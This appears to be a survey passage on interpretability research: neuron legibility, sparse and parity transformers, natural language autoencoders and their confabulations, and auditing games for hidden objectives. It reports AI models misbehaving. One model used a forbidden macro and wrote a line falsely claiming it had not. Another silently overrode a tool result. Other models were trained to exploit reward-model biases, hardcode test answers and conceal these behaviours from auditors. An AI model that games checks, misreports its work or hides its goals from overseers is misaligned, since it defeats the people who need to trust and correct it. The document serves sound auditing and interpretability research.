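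Under superposition, concepts are grouped into neurons almost arbitrarily, so the grouping provides almost no information about them, whereas under recursive generalization it follows a history that researchers can trace.

The weakness of this idea is that a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. Leiphone illustrates it with a chain from yellow rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. If a researcher works out the chain after seeing the neuron, it is hard to say what would count against it. Training records are better evidence because they show whether the offshoots appeared in that order. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked, but in a stronger test, people would also try to tell real groupings from random ones without knowing which were which.

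*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) gives another reason to expect legible neurons. It studies data that falls into clusters, each with its own rule for the right answer. MLPs trained without cluster labels devoted many neurons to a single cluster each, and many of these neurons were active mainly on that cluster. Designs that multiply two signals, as in the formula above, could learn such data from fewer examples. This fits Cammarata's view that newer architectures are cleaner, at least for data made of separate clusters.

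### How legible are neurons in language models?

Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of the poles do mainly one thing, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related things, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The model has about 1.6 million MLP neurons with two poles each, so the remainder is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

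Two studies from 2023 found almost the opposite. Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron in a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Part of the difference may come from the models, since the recent ones are much larger. But the tools and scoring have also changed, and these figures don't show how much each change contributed. A fair comparison would apply the new method to the old models and the old scoring to the new ones.

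Cammarata himself warns against relying on the exact percentages, because they depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation can be before researchers ignore it. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If researchers include weak activations, each neuron responds to more things, though they are usually related.

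*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, gives firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model splits its MLP neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%, or about 0.06 nats if the loss started at 2. A single SAE raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats in the nine models discussed earlier, so zeroing most neuron activations in every layer may do less damage than inserting one SAE.

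They then traced which other parts of the network drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one dominant mode. They tested the neurons' descriptions by giving them to a language model, which could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The model also predicted the neuron's activity token by token. When the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted the predicted values, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

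These results are for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic, that is, they have several unrelated meanings.

### Can a few neurons explain an answer?

Before either Goodfire publication, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had asked how many neurons it takes to explain one behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The parents …", which the model should continue with "are" instead of "is". Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. A circuit's faithfulness is

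(m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m of the full model − m with nothing working).

A unit that is "not working", or disabled, is stuck at its average activation. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.8 and the model with every unit disabled 0, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also disabled the circuit alone. If the circuit is complete, the score should then be close to 0. About 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests, so circuits of neurons were about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features.

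Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output instead of the activations in the middle. Circuits had to be about 100 times larger when measured at the output. The network applies a nonlinear function to each middle activation separately, so rotating these activations would change the result. Researchers call this having a privileged basis. The output has no such operation, so the network could in principle use rotated outputs just as well by rotating the weights that read them.

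Subject-verb agreement is an easy test, but the researchers also traced how the model answers a two-step question that asks for the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step, identifying the state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons.

### What counts as one job?

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, making the word "John" more likely (the program is called John the Ripper). The neuron's automatic description, which is based on its inputs, does not mention John.

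Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs and found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view, but it is narrower than the claim that 90% of poles have one main function. It also shows that a legible neuron may not be very informative, since an auditor who knows that the model is about to write "John" still doesn't know whether the topic is hacking or the Bible.

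Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the percentage, because a neuron that detects V shapes at one end and round shapes at the other counts as two poles with one function each. This is sensible if readers always check the sign, but "90% of poles" does not mean 90% of neurons.

The evidence is mixed on whether neurons are more legible than the alternatives. Leiphone reports Cammarata's finding that SAE features respond several times more broadly than the neurons they are supposed to untangle. But the human participants in the experiment described earlier did better with dictionary parts than with neurons on both image networks.

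### Would the results hold on unusual text?

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous post, points out that the purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate behaviour in new situations. It lists kinds of text on which a neuron's description ought to be tested, including patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and jailbreaks.

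Random text is an easy comparison for the 95% accuracy figure, as it is in the SAE benchmarks, because a description can separate a neuron's typical passages from random ones and still miss a rare use. Tigges and colleagues themselves found one such neuron, which is mostly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. This matters for auditing because, if the rare mode triggered a hidden behaviour, an auditor might label the neuron "Colorado" and miss the behaviour.

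### How many neurons must someone read?

A description can also have legible parts and still be too long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in all four families:

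| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, whereas *SAEBench* recommends 50 to 150 active features for an SAE. The comparison is a little biased against using neurons, since the 2.9% covers the whole network and putting an SAE in every layer would do far more damage than using just one. Researchers who read neurons still have to trade a short description against an accurate one, but they do so when deciding how many neurons to ignore rather than when training the dictionary.

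The model that Goodfire tested looks better, with 320 of 4,096 neurons kept in each layer. But that count leaves out a "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including the shared expert, inneratom-ai put the share of active neurons kept at about 18%, or 12% (roughly 550 per layer) if all the neurons are ranked together.

They also suspect that routers make neurons look cleaner than they are. If a router sends an expert only one kind of token, that expert's neurons will appear to specialise in it. In two mixture-of-experts models, they sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not tried this on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

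These counts are consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons. A model needs thousands of neurons to predict every kind of text well, but only a few may affect the choice between "is" and "are". A short list of neurons could therefore be enough for an auditor with a precise question, but not for one who wants to know everything the model is doing.

### Is the neuron the unit of computation?

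A part can be legible without being the unit the network computes with. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Combinations clearly matter when a model recalls facts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

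In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) take the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. They also raise a problem that would remain even if every part were perfectly legible. Suppose one part writes the direction (1, 0) into the model's main activation and a later part reads along (0.2, 0.98). The connection between them has a strength of 0.2, even if the two are never active on the same text and the connection plays no useful role. Parts share a limited number of dimensions, so a network contains many such accidental connections. Someone who reads the weights to predict behaviour on new text could mistake them for useful ones.

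In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. She expects the main activation to be compressed by something like superposition, because all the layers have to communicate through it, but she does not expect this in the MLP neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. One of her reasons is that the parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons, whereas superposition would imply more.

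De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each number in one model's main activation to the most similar number in another model's, using 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27. It fell only to 0.25 when they randomly rotated the activations, which preserves all the distances but mixes up the individual numbers. The drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models, so the original numbers do have a special status, but a very small one. The best rotation they found gave better matches than the original numbers. So even if MLP neurons were legible, that would not make the individual numbers in the main activation legible.

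Other researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay as a whole. In the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford calls it little more than a hunch, Neel Nanda finds it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and Jacob Hilton says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, since someone could know what most neurons mainly do and still not understand what they do together.

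In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their inputs and outputs, without any extra training. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Training a network to be legible

If a network's neurons are not legible enough, developers could train a different network. The Transformer Circuits Thread lists building models without superposition as one of three strategies for finding interpretable features, alongside dictionary learning.

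OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (November 2025) are the best-known recent attempt to train a network whose own neurons are understandable. Most of their weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and a person can follow the whole algorithm it uses. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

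Setting more weights to zero makes a model less capable, but, as described earlier, a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and more legible. A larger network can compute the same function as a smaller one if its extra units are left unconnected, so its best arrangement of the same number of nonzero weights is at least as good. The Pareto front between capability and legibility can therefore only stay where it is or move outwards as the network grows, provided that training finds the good arrangements.

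However, the OpenAI researchers estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as ordinary models of similar ability.

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) reduced this to an estimated 8 to 14 times by making the activations sparse instead of the weights. Before each MLP, their network rewrites the activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. An SAE does something similar, but here the MLP receives only the rewritten version, so it cannot use anything the features leave out.

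A large dictionary in every layer would normally take too much memory. The parity transformer avoids storing most of it by calculating each feature's direction from the feature's number, written in binary. For a small example, let the directions have four entries. The first three depend on the first, second and third binary digits, and the fourth depends on all three. An entry is −½ if the digits it depends on contain an odd number of ones, and ½ otherwise. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so its direction is (−½, ½, −½, ½). Feature 3 is 011, which gives (½, −½, −½, ½), and the two are perpendicular. In a real network with d dimensions, the rules guarantee that the cosine similarity between any two features is at most

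2/√d + 1/d

in size. With d = 2,048, this is about 0.045.

These directions have no meaning before training, and the network learns to use them, whereas an SAE has to find directions that the network already uses. Mack and colleagues report that the features did at least as well as SAE features on sparse probing and better on absorption, steering and fine-grained interventions. Most features had unrelated meanings at their positive and negative ends, so they split each one in two, much as Cammarata does with neurons.

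Their larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 20 billion tokens of training to reach a loss of 2.808. An ordinary model of that size reached 2.828 after 3 billion tokens. A version of the parity model with extra training terms, meant to make its features more selective and easier to describe, had a slightly higher loss of 2.842, so some trade-off between capability and legibility remains even in this design.

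When an SAE raises the loss, its description of the model is less faithful, but the original model is unharmed. A parity transformer requires extra computation once, during training, and its features are then part of the model itself. But the guarantee covers only what enters the MLPs, and an auditor still has to work out what the features mean. The developer also has to choose the design before training, so it cannot help an auditor examine an ordinary model that already exists.

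## What is gained and lost when activations are translated into prose?

Someone has to work out what an SAE feature or a neuron means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this step by describing an activation in a short piece of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presented the method, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. Unlike a parity transformer, an NLA can describe a model that already exists. But a clear description can be false, and it's hard to tell from the text.

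### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where one token's embedding would normally go. The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a linear step that produces the final vector.

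Let h be the activation, z the verbalizer's description and AR(z) the reconstruction. Training tries to make the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

as small as possible. This is the same reconstruction error as in an SAE, except that the information has to pass through prose instead of a list of feature strengths. The formula does not require z to be true, or even readable.

Training has two stages, the first of which is a warm start. This is needed because a plain copy of the model has never been given an activation in place of a token, so its first descriptions are nonsense. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage,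 the fraction of variance explained is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation h, and each description z receives a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. If one description leads to an error of 0.3 and another to an error of 0.5, training makes the first more likely. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions at the same time. This stage raised the fraction of variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

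### Why the text stays readable

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained went up. This can happen because the reconstructor can learn to reconstruct activations from a private code as easily as from English. The warm start gets the verbalizer to begin with English, and a KL penalty discourages it from drifting away. The penalty compares each token's probability with its probability just after the warm start. If training raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, each use of that token adds log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, to the penalty.

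The verbalizer could also copy out the input instead of describing the activation. It sometimes quotes whole sentences, but descriptions must be under 500 tokens and training includes activations from longer texts, which it can't copy in full.

To look for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same with a publicly released NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Having another model reword a description typically moved the reconstruction only 2% as far as replacing it with a description of a different conversation. But 5% of the rewordings moved it more than 25% as far, and a reader could not have picked these out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough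 training would probably produce a hidden code. They also found that the writing got steadily worse during training.

### Steering with an edited explanation

If a description captures something the model uses, then editing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 described a verse about a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions,

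Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text),

is a steering direction. When they added a large enough multiple of it to the model's activation at the end of the first line, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and one of its new second lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were incoherent.

This result might only show that adding "mouse" to an activation makes the model write about mice. In another experiment, the system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, and the resulting direction made odd answers much more common, even though the edit did not tell the model to choose them. They take this as evidence that the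 description captured the model's belief about its reward.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) prefer a weaker reading in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The direction may act like an extra line in the prompt. If so, the result shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it contains a belief. The result is also fragile, because the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

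### How often are the claims false?

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are false statements about the model or its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this for claims about the input, because anyone can check those against the text. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had a smaller Claude model pick out and judge the claims. About 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, the NLA might name a king from that dynasty whom the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

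Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. This is probably because neighbouring activations share much of the same information, while the verbalizer writes each description separately and is likely to invent something different each time. Suppose that 24% of details are true, that a true detail has a 60% chance of recurring and that a false one has a 20% chance. (The last two numbers are invented.) Then the share of recurring details that are true is

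(0.24 × 0.6) / (0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.2) ≈ 49%.

In this case, recurrence would double the chance that a detail is true, but half of the recurring details would still be false. Checking for recurrence also wouldn't catch an error that the verbalizer tends to make at every token.

### Rebuilding activations from false statements

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, tested whether false claims make reconstruction worse, so that training gradually removes them. It used two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with an ordinary warm start and one warm-started on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the descriptions' claims about the text.

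| Summaries in the warm start | Variance explained after training | True claims after warm start | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although over 99% of its claims were false. Training made the first one's claims less accurate.

The false summaries still usually got the last word of the text right. An advertisement for a textile workshop broke off after "flour or wheat", and Claude's summary contained a made-up list of seven traditional grains but correctly quoted "wheat". The last word may be most of what the reconstructor needs. *Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026) looked at an NLA for Gemma 3 12B, whose descriptions nearly always end with a paragraph about the final token. Removing that paragraph damaged reconstruction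 much more than removing the other two together. When the MATS researchers trained an NLA with only this last paragraph, it still explained 0.67 of the variance.

Training does remove text that is useless for reconstruction. In a third version of the experiment, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbalizer dropped this sentence within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was always the same, it used up space without carrying any information about the activation. A false but related claim can carry quite a lot of that information.

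These NLAs were small and trained on a fifth of the usual number of documents. The one for Opus 4.6 was far more truthful but explained less of the variance (0.61), so variance explained is a poor guide to which NLA makes more true claims.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description only has to identify the right activation to rebuild it, and can be wrong about what the activation does. Their example description makes two claims: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to identify the activation, the second adds nothing to the reconstruction score. A false claim about the model's purpose could then score just as well, even though the purpose is what an auditor wants to know.

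Denamganaï tested a version of this with claims about the input, using the reconstructor to turn each description back into an activation and measuring how close the result was to the real one. The NLA's own description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 73%.

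The geometry helps to explain this. The typical reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error is then roughly

arccos(cos 22° × cos 1.6°) ≈ 22.06°,

so the false claim adds only about 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim intact adds 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor penalises a reworded description much more than a false one.

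However, Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's own description is true. These descriptions are often wrong about specifics, so some of the comparisons may have been between two false claims, where even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer either. The real accuracy at telling true claims from false ones could therefore be higher than 60%. In a different test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the signal was weak and too noisy to verify individual claims.

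### Can training reward truth?

If the reward doesn't depend on whether a description is true, an obvious remedy is to make it do so. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a post from July 2026, first measured what the reconstructor relies on in an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text. Even so, swapping them for others of the same kind reduced the explained variance by 0.22, while rewriting the general themes reduced it by only 0.07. A wrong name can evidently still carry information, perhaps because "James" at least indicates that the text contains a man's first name.

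The post then adds a second term to the reward, the share of names and numbers in the description that appear in the original text. If a description mentions Jake and 17 but only Jake is in the text, this share is 0.5. After 800 more training steps, the average share rose from 0.12 to 0.42 and the variance explained from 0.413 to 0.419.

So for this kind of claim, the original NLA's explanations could have been more accurate with no visible loss in reconstruction. But the new term only checks for matching words, so a sentence can use the right name and still be false. It also can't check claims about what the model is planning, because there is no text to compare them with.

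Other researchers are changing the training in different ways. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) examines whether feedback about a distribution of activations, instead of a single target, would reward information that ordinary reconstruction misses.

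### Checking explanations by other means

In its announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic recommends reading explanations for their themes and checking findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. It does not treat reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true.

One way to check an NLA is to use tests with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five, such as inferring facts about a user, and scores generally rose during training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on a classification test). They accept that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* cites an experiment in which a language model wrote descriptions from the text alone, and the activation could be reconstructed from these about as well as from a real verbalizer's descriptions. An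 auditor who can already read the transcript learns little from an NLA that only describes what can be inferred from the text.

The case studies are better evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". They suspected that the model's training data paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies, and then found such data. In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence an output, supported this.

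It is harder to check whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this belief in descriptions of 50 tokens from each transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Signs also appeared in 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested shifted them in the expected direction.

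Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing "this prompt looks artificial" would behave the same way. This is a fair objection to calling it a belief, though an auditor would want to know about either. They also point out that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden goals, which are the main reason to want the tool. But the Russian example shows that a claim about a model's internals can be checked by looking for evidence elsewhere, such as in its training data. An NLA can help an auditor decide where to look even if many of its explanations are wrong.

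### Activation oracles

An NLA determines what its description covers, so the description may leave out what an auditor cares about. An activation oracle instead takes an activation and a question, such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?", and answers in words. *Activation Oracles* (Anthropic, December 2025) describes how to train one on questions with known answers, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment, and on predicting the text before or after the token that the activation came from.

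This supervised training limits what researchers can train an oracle to do, because they need examples where they already know what the activation contains. The question can also suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because that sounds plausible, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. In one test involving a request for help bypassing electronic locks, an oracle made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

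Oracles made from NLA verbalizers did better than those made directly from Opus 4.6, but more NLA training did not always help. First training the model to reproduce the tokens before an activation was simpler, took less compute, and often worked just as well.

### How do NLAs compare with sparse autoencoders?

The main advantage of an NLA is that its prose can express how concepts relate. In one training task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line of code stating that it had used none. The NLA's output described this line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task. An SAE could at best provide separate features for things like deception, grading and code, and a reader would have to guess how they fit together. But an NLA can get these relationships wrong, as well as the concepts themselves.

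SAE features are easier to trace to part of an activation than an NLA's sentences are, because a researcher can subtract one feature's contribution and see what changes. With an NLA, nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence, and the verbalizer may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Deleting a sentence and rerunning the reconstructor shows how the reconstructor uses that sentence, but not why the verbalizer wrote it.

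NLAs also take much more computation to use than SAEs. An SAE encodes an activation with one matrix multiplication, while an NLA writes about 500 tokens. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. The reinforcement learning for one 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

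Stability is the least studied of these goals. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so two descriptions of the same activation will differ, though a reader can compare several to find what they share. Differences between training runs are more worrying. In the MATS experiment, two NLAs for the same model reached nearly the same reconstruction score, but their descriptions contained very different claims. However, their warm starts were much further apart than two random seeds would be. A fair comparison with SAEs would require training several NLAs that differ only in their seeds and measuring how many of their claims agree.

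Researchers can also use each method to check the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported their NLAs' output, although the features were often too broad to confirm specific claims. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed the directions of SAE features into a verbalizer and sometimes got sensible labels, but they call the test very unscientific and do not know why it works.

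Both methods can miss information, but for different reasons. Besides having gaps in its dictionary, an SAE may miss information stored in a form that a sum of directions can't capture. An NLA might be able to read such information, but a model may be unable to put some of what it represents into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe that trigger, even though other white-box tools can detect it.

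## Which tools help an auditor find hidden behaviour?

The most direct way to test an auditing tool is an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, researchers can count how often auditors succeed with and without each tool.

### The first auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The target model's hidden objective is to get high scores from its reward model, the system that scores a language model's replies during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was first trained on text that included invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases common to all reward models. The biases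 range from harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

To win, an auditor must discover that the model has learned about errors in reward models and is exploiting them. Noticing the chocolate is not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played found the hidden objective.

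People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic replaced them with an investigator agent, a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, and its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, four would be enough to include a correct one 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). So the agents probably tended to make the same mistakes, or else some correct answers were lost when the findings were combined.

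Anthropic judged that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to winning. But the SAE helped only if it was trained on the same data as the target model, including the documents about the Oxford study. Agents with an SAE trained on other text failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the successful SAE was in effect a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Stability also matters to an auditor, since changing the SAE's training data changed whether the agent could find the answer.

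The 13% and 42% figures may be too high for an unfamiliar target, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them.

### AuditBench

Testing on a single model cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models, all from Llama 3.3 70B. They used 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to the tests. They trained each behaviour into four models, one for each combination of two ways to teach the behaviour and two ways to teach the model to hide it.

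Half of the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing it. At that stage, many models would confess to the behaviour. In an earlier account of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a confession rate of about 51% for document models and 9% for transcript models. They then trained each model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on replies with the confessions removed or KTO, a method that also penalises confessions and was more effective.

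The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each model, which made 896 runs per configuration.

Three of the black-box tools change how the target produces text. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's message instead of a reply. With text completion, the target continues text that has no chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The table shows average success rates over all 56 models.

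| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri (summaries from a separate auditing agent) | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

(These are corrected figures. In the first release, a mistake in the training data made some KTO models write the user's next message as well as their own.)

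The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which shows what words the model would produce if an activation from a middle layer went straight to the output. On document models with SFT concealment, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on transcript models with SFT concealment, and lowered the rate by about 3.5 percentage points on KTO models. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on prefilled confessions did best. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

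Most of the scaffolded tools' lead comes from the document models. Text completion found 87% of the behaviours in document models with SFT concealment and 83% in those with KTO. Since all four model types count equally, its overall rate of 58% implies an average of only about 31% on transcript models. Unsurprisingly, a model trained on documents about its hidden behaviour reveals that behaviour when asked to write documents. On the hardest models, which combined transcripts with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

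The white-box tools were also at a disadvantage because the SAE, oracle and logit-lens outputs always came from the same 50 generic prompts, whereas an agent could give a scaffolded tool a hint about what to look for. This matters for behaviours that need a particular trigger. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped to find this. Scaffolded user sampling, which makes the target write the user's part, found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the target invented users who worked at Anthropic.

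SAEs did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 when guided by SAE features about AI governance and regulation. But on the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

### Why accurate evidence may not help

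Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without an agent. In one test, a language model read all of the output at once and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether a single piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools produced good evidence in these tests but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes for it.

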